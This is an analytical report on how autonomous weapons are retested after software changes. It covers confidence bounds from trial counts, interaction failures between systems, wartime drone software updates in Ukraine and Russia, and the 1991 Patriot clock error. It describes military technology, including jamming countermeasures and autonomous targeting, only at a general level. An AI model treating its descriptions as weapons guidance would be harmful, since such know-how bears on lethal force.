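# Revalidating autonomous weapons when their software changes every week

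## What a weapon test shows and why a software change can end its validity

An autonomous weapon is one whose software does some of the work of finding, choosing or striking a target without a person steering it at that moment. Some are large air-defence systems that track and engage incoming missiles. Others are small drones with terminal guidance, software that steers a munition over the last stretch to its target, often after an operator has chosen that target. Armed forces test such weapons before fielding them, and commanders rely on the results to decide where to use a weapon and how close to their own troops.

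A weapon test provides evidence about the software version that was tested. When a developer changes that software, someone has to revalidate the weapon, which means establishing again that it does what its users need and stays within its limits. Where software changes every few years, revalidation can take months without much objection. In the war between Ukraine and Russia, both sides change drone software within weeks or days, so a test that took months would end after the version it examined had left service. The practical problem is deciding how much of the old evidence still applies after a change and how much new testing is needed to replace the rest.

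### Kinds of test

Contractors and government testers run developmental tests to get feedback on a system's design before production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The government runs the operational test later. *Title 10 US Code*, the federal law on the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users.

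The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the standing instruction on operational testing, also requires that the weapons in the main operational test match what the troops will receive, including the software, and that the contractor's employees take part only in the roles they will have in real operations. Otherwise, a company engineer who knows that the camera needs a restart before launch would restart it without thinking, and the test would miss a fault that an infantryman would find on his first day. Good developmental results also do not guarantee good operational ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

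Regression tests matter most once a weapon is in service and changing. A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to see whether something that worked before has stopped working. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) emphasizes testing after a modification to find defects in unchanged areas of the software. The manual's baseline schedule has developers and testers run regression tests three times before a release: while the developer builds the software, before it leaves the test environment, and before it enters the production environment.

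Commercial software teams automate most of this through continuous integration. Programmers merge code changes often, and each time a server builds the whole program and runs the stored tests, so they learn within minutes or hours if something broke. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a version of this for autonomous weapons, using simulation, real hardware connected to the simulation, and monitoring of systems already in the field. It also notes that current policy does not always support continuous testing. That may change, since GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year.

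Automated tests are valuable because they are easy to repeat. But each one checks only a condition that somebody thought to write down, and usually no soldier or enemy takes part.

### What counts as software

A drone's software includes code, the instructions that programmers wrote and can read. A modern drone may also carry a recognition model, and the drone's behavior then depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets from example images. The software may also include threat data, such as a table that matches radar signals to the weapons that emit them. It also has settings, such as the recognition score at which the guidance locks on to an object. If a technician lowers that threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 because the drones keep missing camouflaged trucks, the drone will attack objects that it would have passed over, even though the code and the weights are unchanged.

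Changes to a model's weights deserve more suspicion than changes to code, because a reviewer can often read a ten-line code change and say what it affects. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), notes that training the same model repeatedly on the same inputs can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on other hardware, so even moving an unchanged model to a cheaper chip is worth testing. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, where people label the training examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

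### The four conditions of a result

A test result such as "the drone hit 18 of 20 vehicles" leaves out the conditions of the test. In this imaginary example, the drone might have been running version 4.2 of its software, with a particular camera and threat file, over dry farmland in daylight, against parked vehicles that nobody was defending with a jammer. The result is direct evidence only where the software version, configuration, environment and opponent are all the same as in the test.

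The version is the release of the software. The configuration is the exact combination of hardware, code, model weights, data files and settings in one weapon. Two drones can have the same version number but different configurations, for example because one has a replacement camera or last month's threat file.

A weapon's environment includes its task as well as the terrain, weather, and light. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out how to do so with the same bomb. They would have learned little about this from tests against buildings. An autonomous weapon has no crew in continuous control to adapt in this way, and the department expects testers to do most of the work of showing whether the weapon itself can adapt.

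The opponent could be counted as part of the environment, but it is treated separately here because, unlike fog, it reacts to changes in the weapon. A jamming crew that sees drones getting through will try another frequency.

### Two ways a result goes stale

A test result can lose its validity when the weapon's owner updates the software, or when the enemy changes something while the software stays the same. The US Department of Defense's instruction provides for follow-on operational testing after modifications to a system and when new threats, targets, missions or operating environments appear.

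An owner's update and an enemy's change call for different work. The owner knows what an update changes and when it is due, and can hold it back until the tests are done, but an enemy's change comes without notice, and the first sign of it may be a run of misses. Regression tests are close to useless against an enemy's change. If the stored tests contain last month's jamming signal, the software will keep passing them even after a new signal has stopped the weapon from working at the front. The owner needs a recording of the new signal, and getting one is a job more for intelligence officers and frontline crews than for programmers.

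In practice, a weapon's owner usually responds to an enemy's change with a software update, which then puts the owner's test results in doubt.

Systems that keep learning after deployment change without anyone issuing a release. The Department of Defense describes test results for such systems as "only a snapshot" and adds that the systems are not yet widespread.

### Three hundred trials, then twenty

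A small calculation shows how much an update can cost. Suppose testers run 300 trials of a drone's abort function, which should break off an attack on the operator's command, and it works every time. This does not prove that the function never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, though, a clean run of 300 would happen only about one time in twenty, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after $n$ clean trials the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

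$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred repeats of one easy shot would satisfy the formula but provide little evidence about how the weapon performs on hard ones.

Now the developer ships an update, and the testers have time for 20 trials of the new version, all of which succeed. Taken alone, these trials give $p \approx 0.14$, so the testers can now say only that the failure rate is below about 14%. The bound is higher because there were fewer trials, and the abort function very likely works as well as it did before. But that judgment rests on somebody's opinion of the update, because 20 successes are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10%.

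Getting back to 1% through trials alone would take about 300 new trials with no failures. A team that releases every week would need to run more than 40 a day. Simulation can easily supply that many, but simulated trials are evidence about the real weapon only to the extent that the simulator matches it, and that match needs its own evidence.

The other way to return to a low bound is to argue that the update could not have affected the behavior tested. If the argument holds, the old trials still count, so all 320 go into the formula and the bound is about 0.9%. The difference between 14% and 0.9% then depends entirely on the argument, so it matters what a good one contains.

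The changed part must first be isolated, so that the new code cannot alter the memory, data or commands that the abort function uses. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends designing weapons so that engineers can separate safety-critical code from the rest, test changes to it thoroughly, and test other changes more lightly. This separation costs money at the start and requires a modular design. The same guidebook warns that modular designs can hide growing dependencies between components, which can then interact in unintended ways. A block diagram that shows two components as separate is therefore weak evidence of isolation, and evidence that the processor's memory protection blocks the access is much better.

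Isolating the tested part from a software change does not keep its test results valid if its inputs change. For example, an update to the camera driver might brighten the picture in poor light. The terminal guidance code would be byte-for-byte identical, but the earlier trials would be weak evidence of how it will steer at dusk, because it would be working on pictures unlike the ones in those trials.

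People forget that a test result also depends on timing. For example, an update might add a logging task that takes processor time and delays each steering command by 80 milliseconds. A drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 3.2 metres during that delay. The guidance code has not changed, and it receives the same pictures in the same order.

The guidebook recommends setting out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a document that states a claim, the argument and evidence for it, and the known challenges that might defeat it. Writing the argument down at least gives others a chance to dispute it. That seems quite valuable, because the people best placed to make the argument are usually the developers, who usually want the release to go out.

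The owner mostly can't use the argument for a retrained recognition model. Retraining can shift weights throughout the model, so there may be no changed part to isolate, and a model that scores better on average can still fail in some cases that its predecessor got right. Old trials may still count for the motors and the radio, but the owner again has only something like the 20 trials to show what the drone will recognize as a tank.

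### Why testing each part does not establish interaction behavior

Everything so far concerns a single weapon. Interaction behavior is how a system responds to enemy weapons, friendly weapons and people that are also responding to it.

In a hypothetical example, a reconnaissance drone carries software that makes it dive and accelerate whenever a tracking radar locks on, because a lock often means a missile is coming. A friendly air-defence battery carries software that raises the threat score of any unidentified aircraft that dives and accelerates, because attacking aircraft do that. The drone's testers play a recorded radar lock at the drone 300 times, and it dives every time. The battery's testers fly target aircraft past the radar, some diving and some level, and the software scores them all correctly.

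The two systems then meet over the same village. The battery locks its radar onto the drone for a routine check of an unidentified aircraft, and the drone dives. The dive raises the score, so the battery holds the lock. The drone therefore keeps diving, and the score passes the threshold for firing. Both programs did what their tests had shown, but no number of trials of either system alone would have produced this loop. The drone's test used a recording, which could not hold its lock longer when the drone dived, and the battery's test used a target aircraft on a set course, which could not dive when the radar locked on.

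The Department of Defense includes this in its definition of a system-of-systems, in which independent systems together produce behavior "that they cannot produce alone". Its instruction also requires an interoperability certification before an upgrade is fielded. But the department's software manual defines interoperability testing as testing the exchange of information, data and services, and the drone and the battery exchange none. One emits radar energy and the other moves. An operational test might well catch the problem if both were on the range. The manual calls for each operational test event to include the surrounding systems, but testers have to use stand-ins for the real enemy.

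Interaction between systems also weakens the argument for carrying old trial results forward. The drone's developer can show that an update to the drone's own software didn't change the drone's inputs. But some of those inputs come from the battery, whose developer may have shipped an update too. The drone and battery that meet over the village are then a combination nobody has tested, even if each developer's argument about their own system is sound.

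## How Ukraine and Russia update drone software during the war

Most of the small strike drones in the war are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. The great majority of drones on both sides run open-source software. Betaflight controls the motors and sensors, and ELRS handles the radio link to the pilot. Anyone who can program can change either of them. A master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces wrote one of the more detailed public accounts of a group doing this release after release. The account, written for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, is about Russian programmers.

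### A Russian fix and its side effect

Ukrainian electronic warfare crews had learned to imitate the radio commands of Russian pilots. They could crash a Russian drone by ordering it to stop its motors in mid-air or flip upside down. In 2024, a Russian group that had started out collecting donations for army units began modifying ELRS. That August it named its version TLRS 5.2, and it released a tenth version almost a year later. The programmers gave pilots a much wider choice of frequencies. By their own account, they also replaced the radio's method of hopping between frequencies to make false commands harder to produce. They made drones keep flying longer after losing their signal, and they disabled the command that stops the motors in flight.

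The last change presumably worked, because a Ukrainian crew cannot crash a drone with a command that the drone ignores. But the drone also ignored the command from its own pilot. Once a soldier had armed the drone, which means enabling its motors, he could not switch them off, and this led to some injuries. A regression test would have caught this in about a minute. The tester would remove the propellers, arm the drone on a bench, send the stop command and see whether the motors stopped. It is not known whether the programmers checked and accepted the risk, or never thought about the pilot standing next to the drone.

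The group also modifies Betaflight. Its version 7.7, released on 16 December 2025, reportedly warns the pilot whenever the drone receives a stop command. The pilot knows he didn't send it, so he can infer that a Ukrainian crew is close enough to reach the drone. Stop commands once only brought down Russian drones, but now they help reveal the crews that send them, even if those crews haven't changed their own equipment.

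The Swedish author infers that troops were continuously reporting back to the group, because it released updates monthly or even bi-weekly and knew which version still worked best in which area. He thinks units still get TLRS through the messaging app Telegram, although the group says it has stopped development. He mentions no official who approves releases, and no testing before release apart from use at the front. He counts at least 25 builds of this kind, about four of which received regular updates during 2025.

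Larger Russian programmes seem to move more slowly. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* says that Russia innovates more slowly, then deploys in volume once an idea has been shown to work. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) gives the example of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target chosen by its operator. Its developers first tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. The institute also reports that the Kremlin has kept volunteer groups away from the front or severely limited their crowdfunding. Programmers who cannot visit the crews will probably hear about failures later and in less detail, so the fast volunteer cycle may not last.

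### How a complaint travels in Ukraine

A Ukrainian crew with a failing drone may take the problem to the manufacturer or to a workshop in its own brigade. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare is Spurring a US Military Shift*, a company commander in the 38th Marine Brigade, callsign "Saint", says that some manufacturers have adjusted their drones to his unit's needs. A product officer at a drone company describes going to the front to talk to crews. The commander of another unit, the Paskuda Group, shares what he learns only with other soldiers, because he thinks companies take the units' ideas and sell them back. An officer of the 3rd Assault Brigade told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that every battalion in the brigade, or even every company, has its own drone lab. Most are small, but one had grown to 120 people.

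This can also break down. TechRadar describes manufacturers that sign large contracts and then never hear from the troops who use their drones.

Even when a complaint arrives, the software may not be at fault. Saint attributes around 30% of the problems in his unit to technical faults such as disconnected cameras and up to 20% of its failures to human error. He names "electronic miscommunication" as the leading cause. A programmer who hears only that the drone missed, and has no log or video, cannot tell which of these happened and may change guidance code that was working.

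Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian developer, told Euromaidan Press in *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that it trains its AI models in its own photorealistic simulator, then fine-tunes them on real drones and customizes them for each type of drone. Small units such as the Paskuda Group do less, assembling a device and testing it in a field before taking it into combat. KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, describes testing in combat rather than in controlled environments as pivotal to Ukraine's whole military AI sector.

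Combat testing can discredit a technology when one product is bad. Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, according to Twist's chief executive, Viktor Sakharchuk. Then a company began selling cheap guidance kits without any training, soldiers configured them poorly, and the drones missed. By June interest had collapsed. Soldiers could not easily tell whether the fault lay with the kits or with AI guidance itself, so the better developers lost customers as well.

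### How long a cycle takes

Radio software changes fastest, and the best evidence for its pace comes from the Russian group. Its updates are described as "monthly or even bi-weekly", where "bi-weekly" more likely means every two weeks than twice a week. The software went from version 5.2 to a tenth version in almost a year, which is only about five major versions, so many of the updates must have been small.

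Jammers take longer to update because they may need new antennas and amplifiers. KSE Institute reported in March 2026 that after Ukrainian forces detected drones operating at 500–600 MHz, new jammers for that band reached the front within two to three months. The institute also says that software accounts for 60–80% of the capability of many current electronic warfare systems, so developers can presumably make some changes much sooner. An executive at Falcons, a Ukrainian maker of radio detectors, said in *Ukrainian startups are reinventing electronic warefare to suppress deadly drone attacks* (Electronics360, 2025) that even the most advanced equipment becomes obsolete in less than six months.

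A hardware change can also make software updates to jammers useless. In 2024, Russian forces turned to fiber-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot and so have no radio link to jam. KSE Institute estimates that they make up about 15% of Russian drones.

Most published dates for navigation and guidance are for first releases. The chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, said in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* that the company spent nearly two years engineering its main guidance module. F-Drones, which makes the LITAVR interceptor drone, began testing terminal guidance in 2025. It has installed the system on every new LITAVR since March 2026 and upgrades older ones separately, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, a report on the news site Censor.NET. Neither company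 has made public how often it has changed the guidance since then.

The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that Ukrainian developers train small recognition models on small datasets, partly so that they can retrain them quickly when the battlefield changes, but it gives no figure for how long retraining takes. Retraining time doesn't include the time needed to check the new model for negative flips, which are cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

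There is little evidence for weekly updates. *Ukraine's defense industry rapidly innovates drones in seven-day cycles*, a machine-written summary from PulseAugur, claims that Ukraine overcomes new Russian jamming within about seven days, but no release record supports this. The UNITED24 Media report says that improvised weapons can appear on the battlefield "within days", but it is describing soldiers building things like a bomb from a drink can, which is little evidence about guidance software. The fastest documented software cycle is therefore Russian, at about two weeks. The real pace may well be faster, since neither side has any reason to publish its release dates.

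Having two weeks instead of one would not make testing much easier, because testers would still have to run more than 21 trials a day to complete the 300 abort trials in the earlier example.

### The Fourth Law's guidance modules

The Fourth Law's module, TFL-1, is a small onboard computer that steers the drone to a target the pilot has selected on the video. *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reported that the module takes control for the last 500 metres. In July 2026, DroneXL reported that the companies behind the Kolibri 10 Advance, a new drone with the same module, advertised 1,000 metres, even against a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. DroneXL noted that the human still finds the target and commits to the strike. The drone can finish its attack after losing all contact with the operator, which defeats jamming but also means the operator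 cannot call off the attack.

The company's second module, TFL-2, drops bombs. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's arms industry, the operator designates a target, and the module then tracks it, allows for wind, speed and altitude, releases the bomb and returns control to the operator. The company plans to add autonomous search and destroy, in which no operator would pick the target, at a later stage.

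Most of the success rates come from people with a product to sell. The Fourth Law claims that TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as successful while raising the cost of a drone by 10–20%. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of around 80% for the company's own drone with the module. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises success from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to four-fold improvement, though by its figures the gain could be from 3.5-fold to eight-fold. It adds that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target, so different sources may not count the same strike as a success.

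One pair of figures allows a comparison between trials and combat. In early tests, TFL-1 hit its target in all ten launches. The 412th Nemesis brigade later bought 100 modules and reported a success rate of about 50% in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision, in *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Ten clean launches are weak evidence to begin with, as they show only that the failure rate was below about 26%. But the gap is unlikely to be luck. If combat made no difference, and ten of the 30 launches failed, the probability that all ten failures would fall among the 20 combat launches is

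$$\binom{20}{10} \Big/ \binom{30}{10} \approx 0.006$$

So something about combat very likely lowered the success rate, though not necessarily the guidance. Jamming may have brought down some drones before the module took over, and the crews were new to the module. It is also possible that the brigade counted whole missions while the testers counted only final approaches.

Soldiers who have used other AI targeting systems have described problems that a short trial can miss, for example if it uses only a parked truck in an open field. A drone commander in the Khartiia brigade told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with metallic reflections for vehicles. He found it most useful when the target was already burning. A pilot in another brigade said that it struggled with vehicles driving over uneven ground.

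More than a dozen manufacturers can fit TFL-1 to their drones, which makes it harder to apply results from one drone to another. KSE Institute warns that fitting guidance software to another maker's drone is far from "plug-and-play", because the developer may have designed the software for a different camera or processor. The 50% figure is specific to whatever configuration and software version the Nemesis brigade was flying, and nobody has named the version.

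### Swarmer's group-control software

Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, sells software that coordinates groups of drones. The operator sets an objective, and the software divides the work among the drones and reassigns it if one fails. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has full information about all the others and can make decisions without a leader. He says a swarm can now include up to 690 drones.

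Swarmer's combat record is unclear. The company reportedly counts more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but Euromaidan Press put the number of swarm missions at just over a hundred in mid-2025. The larger number may include every flight that used any of the company's software. In spring 2026 Swarmer was still working to bring groups of ten or more FPV drones into operational use. A Ukrainian colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". The Fourth Law, which has its own plans for swarms, says many so-called swarms involve only basic coordination.

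An interviewer asked Kupriienko whether one drone's mistake could set off a chain of wrong decisions. He agreed that mistakes are possible and said that the company follows the self-driving car industry in trying to lower the error rate and make every error traceable, so that engineers can find the cause and keep the error from happening again. He has also said that a human can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". The software therefore has to handle lost communications, navigation errors and faulty payloads by itself.

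Tracing errors is good practice, and each traced error can become a regression test, but this works less well when an error spreads from one drone to others. If one drone mistakes a puddle for a vehicle and reports it, the software may send three others to attack the same spot. Engineers can store the picture of the puddle and check that the next version classifies it correctly. But the chain of errors also depends on where the other drones are, what they have already reported and how the software divides the work. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 690 form 237,705. No test team can try more than a small fraction of the possible situations, and an update to the task-sharing code may change the outcome of all of them. Self-driving cars also face an easier problem in one respect, because other drivers rarely try to fool them.

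Kupriienko compares the operator's role to assigning a "kill box", an area in which the drones may search for and strike tanks or jammers. The person who assigns it remains responsible for making sure no civilians are inside. Kupriienko insists that the drones only follow preset priorities. They still have more autonomy than TFL-1 provides, because the human chooses an area and a type of target, and the software chooses the particular object.

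### Russia's V2U

The most autonomous weapon in published accounts of the war is probably Russia's V2U, a strike drone that Ukrainian observers first noticed in February 2025. *Arms Trends in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) says it uses a civilian NVIDIA computing module in a Chinese-made unit, a good camera and a large set of stored images to fly, find targets and attack them on its own. The Institute for the Study of War described what appears to be the same drone in June 2025 without naming it. A Ukrainian specialist had observed six flying together on 18 May, with wings in different colors so they could recognize each other. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. The drone reportedly selects its own target and needs no operator to authorize the strike.

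These accounts come from Ukrainian observers. Wreckage can show which computer the drone carried, but it reveals little about how often the software chose correctly. No success rate or update record for the V2U seems to be public. Earlier Russian systems give some reason to doubt its accuracy. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian strike drone, lock on to an armored vehicle and then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris.

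If the drones use their colored wings to coordinate, then paint is part of the configuration, and a batch in a slightly different shade might behave differently with identical software. The electronics have also spread. By April 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence had confirmed that a drone used in a strike on Kyiv had the same components. As with TFL-1, test results from one airframe may not hold for another.

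Fully independent targeting remains rare on both sides. CSIS found in early 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and KSE Institute wrote a year later that in Ukrainian practice a human still makes the final decision to engage.

### Who approves a new drone, and a new version

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence clears new models for supply to the armed forces through a procedure called codification. It has codified both TFL-1 as a separate product and drones that carry it, such as the UB60D, as Smith (2026) reported in April in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*. Units can then order the drones through state systems, including Brave1 Market, which is run by the government's defence technology programme, Brave1. Units can pay there with points earned for confirmed strikes.

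On 2 March 2026, the government made codification easier by no longer requiring the state to confirm an urgent need for a product first, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026) that it codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same months of 2025. That is about six a day, but the models range from armored vehicles to interceptor drones, so the rate is weak evidence of how closely anyone examined a particular drone's software.

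It is unclear whether a software change alone requires a new codification, because the procedure applies to models and a guidance update may not change a drone's model name or specifications. F-Drones' separate upgrades of its older interceptors could show how the rule is applied, but whether they needed new approval is not public. Codification also doesn't cover every change. Brigades build and modify drones for their own use, and KSE Institute notes that this work never goes through formal procurement. The institute also says that Ukraine's plan for regulating AI excludes military uses.

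The state does help developers test their software. In January 2026 Brave1 and the American software company Palantir opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where developers can train and test models for interceptor drones on visual and thermal recordings of targets, including Russia's long-range Shahed drones. This would suit regression tests well, because a developer could run each new model on the same recordings as the last one. But recordings can't show how a Shahed would react to the interceptor being tested, and Euromaidan Press raises the possibility that Russia could program its drones to swerve when they detect one.

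The ministry launched the A1 defence AI center in April 2026 with British support. Its chief executive told Resilience Media that it would be the government's "in-house developer" of technical products for the defence sector. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the center is developing simulation environments for testing. Unlike recordings, these could provide an opponent that reacts, provided it behaves like the real enemy. TechUkraine, in *From Combat Data to Battlefield Dominance* (2026), describes the chance to test work immediately in real-world conditions as another attraction for engineers.

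### Combat as a source of test data

Combat tests a weapon against an enemy who is trying to make it fail, which a test range can only imitate. A module on thousands of drones will also meet more kinds of weather, terrain and jamming in a month than a test team could arrange in a year. The ministry now relies on this kind of evidence when it buys drones. An order that the anti-corruption agency NACP (2026) described in March bases drone requirements on battlefield data and verified effectiveness in combat.

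Failures are more likely than successes to be missing from the data, though. A strike drone that misses usually destroys itself or disappears. With terminal guidance, the drone may already have lost its link to the pilot, so nobody sees its last seconds unless another drone is watching. The points system rewards confirmed strikes, so units have more reason to document hits than misses. A change in the hit rate after an update may also have nothing to do with the update. If a brigade's success rate rises from 50% to 60% in the same week that the Russian jamming crew opposite moves away, the new version will look better than it is.

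Developers could correct for some of this by recording the software version and conditions of every launch and flying the old and new versions side by side for a while. Some may already do so. KSE Institute advises investors to examine companies' mission logs, which suggests that useful logs exist. But no regression test results for TFL-1, Swarmer's software or any of the Russian builds appear to be public, and the success rates are published without the software version that produced them. An outsider can therefore learn that a drone hit its target in half of its first 20 combat uses, but not whether the next update made it better or worse.

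## Wartime patches to the Patriot missile system in 1991

Much more is public about one older wartime patch, because Congress had auditors investigate it. On the evening of 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse the US Army was using as a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding about 100. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit assigned to protect the nearby air base, never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an arithmetic error in the battery's software. The Army had already written a corrected version, which reached Dhahran the next day.

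### How the radar came to look in the wrong place

Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. Each battery had one radar, a control station and eight launchers, and was meant to operate in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 mph.

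The radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and sets a window, called the range gate, around that place. The radar then processes only what appears inside the window. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it; otherwise it treats the first detection as a false alarm.

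The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the crew had last started the system. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software used a truncated value. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out the size of the error in SIAM News in July 1992. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was

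$$0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20})$$

which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the converted time was therefore behind by

$$360{,}000 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.3433 \text{ seconds}$$

A third of a second matters because the target covers more than a mile every second. GAO calculated how far the window would move. The percentages below for one hour and 100 hours are scaled proportionally from GAO's figures.

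| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

At a shift of 50%, the missile is at the edge of the window and the system can no longer track it. The distances in metres imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which is faster than the 3,750 mph that GAO gives elsewhere. At that lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The percentages come from a measured shift of 20% after eight hours, so they don't depend on the speed, and the Scud was far outside the window in either case.

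### Five days to write the fix, ten to deliver it

That measurement came from Israel. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software.

The office released a corrected version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window and said a software change was coming, but it didn't say how long was too long. Officials assumed that crews outside Israel weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They could have calculated the limit by simple proportion, since a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours, but GAO found that they never used the Israeli data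 to do so.

*Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) cites a report in Aviation Week that tapes of the corrected software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, without the highest delivery priority. GAO reports that the software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, and Army officials blamed the delay on arranging wartime transport. The two accounts are consistent if the tape for Dhahran took two days to get there from Riyadh.

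Accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents, reported that technicians thought the problem was minor and that no alert bulletins went to operators in the field. Perhaps the 21 February message reached headquarters but went no further. Even a crew that received it would not have learned from it when to restart the system.

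The software fix took five days to write and another ten to deliver. Installing it meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours. A restart took only 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which removed the error for the next few hours. The project office could have told crews to restart their systems as soon as it understood the Israeli data, without waiting for new software.

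Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived at 8:32 pm on 25 February, so it was last restarted no later than the afternoon of the 21st, the day of the warning. By GAO's 20-hour figure, it had been unable to track a Scud since about midday on the 22nd at the latest. Iraq fired two Scuds at Dhahran early on the 23rd, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq’s Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. Patriots did not engage one because its path posed no threat, and the other broke up in flight, so the attack probably did not alert the crew to the problem. The only other battery in range was out of action on the 25th.

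Faster delivery of the corrected software might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because it would only have given Alpha Battery a chance to fire. Saǧlam cites a separate GAO review that found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements in the war. The Army recorded too little to show whether the other 91% failed. Still, the slow delivery may have contributed to the soldiers' deaths, because it left them with no defence against a missile that a working battery might have stopped.

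### A better routine in only some places

GAO's explanation leaves it unclear why the clock error affected the prediction of where a missile would be. The computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to make that prediction. If both clock readings are behind by the same third of a second, subtracting them removes the error. In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) passes on a question from a safety mailing list about why the software needed the time since start-up at all.

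Skeel noticed the same problem and inquired further. He reported that when programmers adapted the Patriot's old software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers didn't insert it in all of them. The computer then took a time converted by the new routine and subtracted a time converted the old way.

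For example, suppose two pulses are exactly one second apart after 100 hours of running. The old conversion gives 359,999.6567 seconds for the first and 360,000.6567 for the second. The difference is one second, to within about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. If the second pulse goes through the new routine instead, its time is 360,001.0000 and the difference becomes 1.3433 seconds. The computer then looks for the Scud where it will be about a third of a second later.

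The new routine made the time of each pulse more accurate but introduced an error into the calculated interval between two pulses. The programmers could safely have used the old conversion everywhere or the new one everywhere. A partial fix can break an undocumented dependency between parts of a program. While every part had the same error, nobody needed to know that the parts had to match.

GAO's official report supports part of Skeel's account. GAO's staff examined the Patriot's programs and the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy. Their figures for the clock error match Skeel's arithmetic to four decimal places, and they confirm that the Army modified the software six times during the conflict. But GAO doesn't mention a partly inserted routine, and Skeel names no source for it. The University of Texas' *Disasters due to rounding error* endorses Skeel's account over GAO's, and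 Saǧlam repeats it, but neither adds evidence.

Part of Skeel's account follows from GAO's figures, though. An error that grows with running time would cancel if the software converted both clock times in the same way, so the software almost certainly mixed a truncated time with a more exact one. The claim that a wartime patch introduced this mismatch is weaker, because it depends on Skeel's unnamed informants. The mismatch could also have been in the software unnoticed for years, since it would have moved the window by only about nine metres for an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph after four hours of running.

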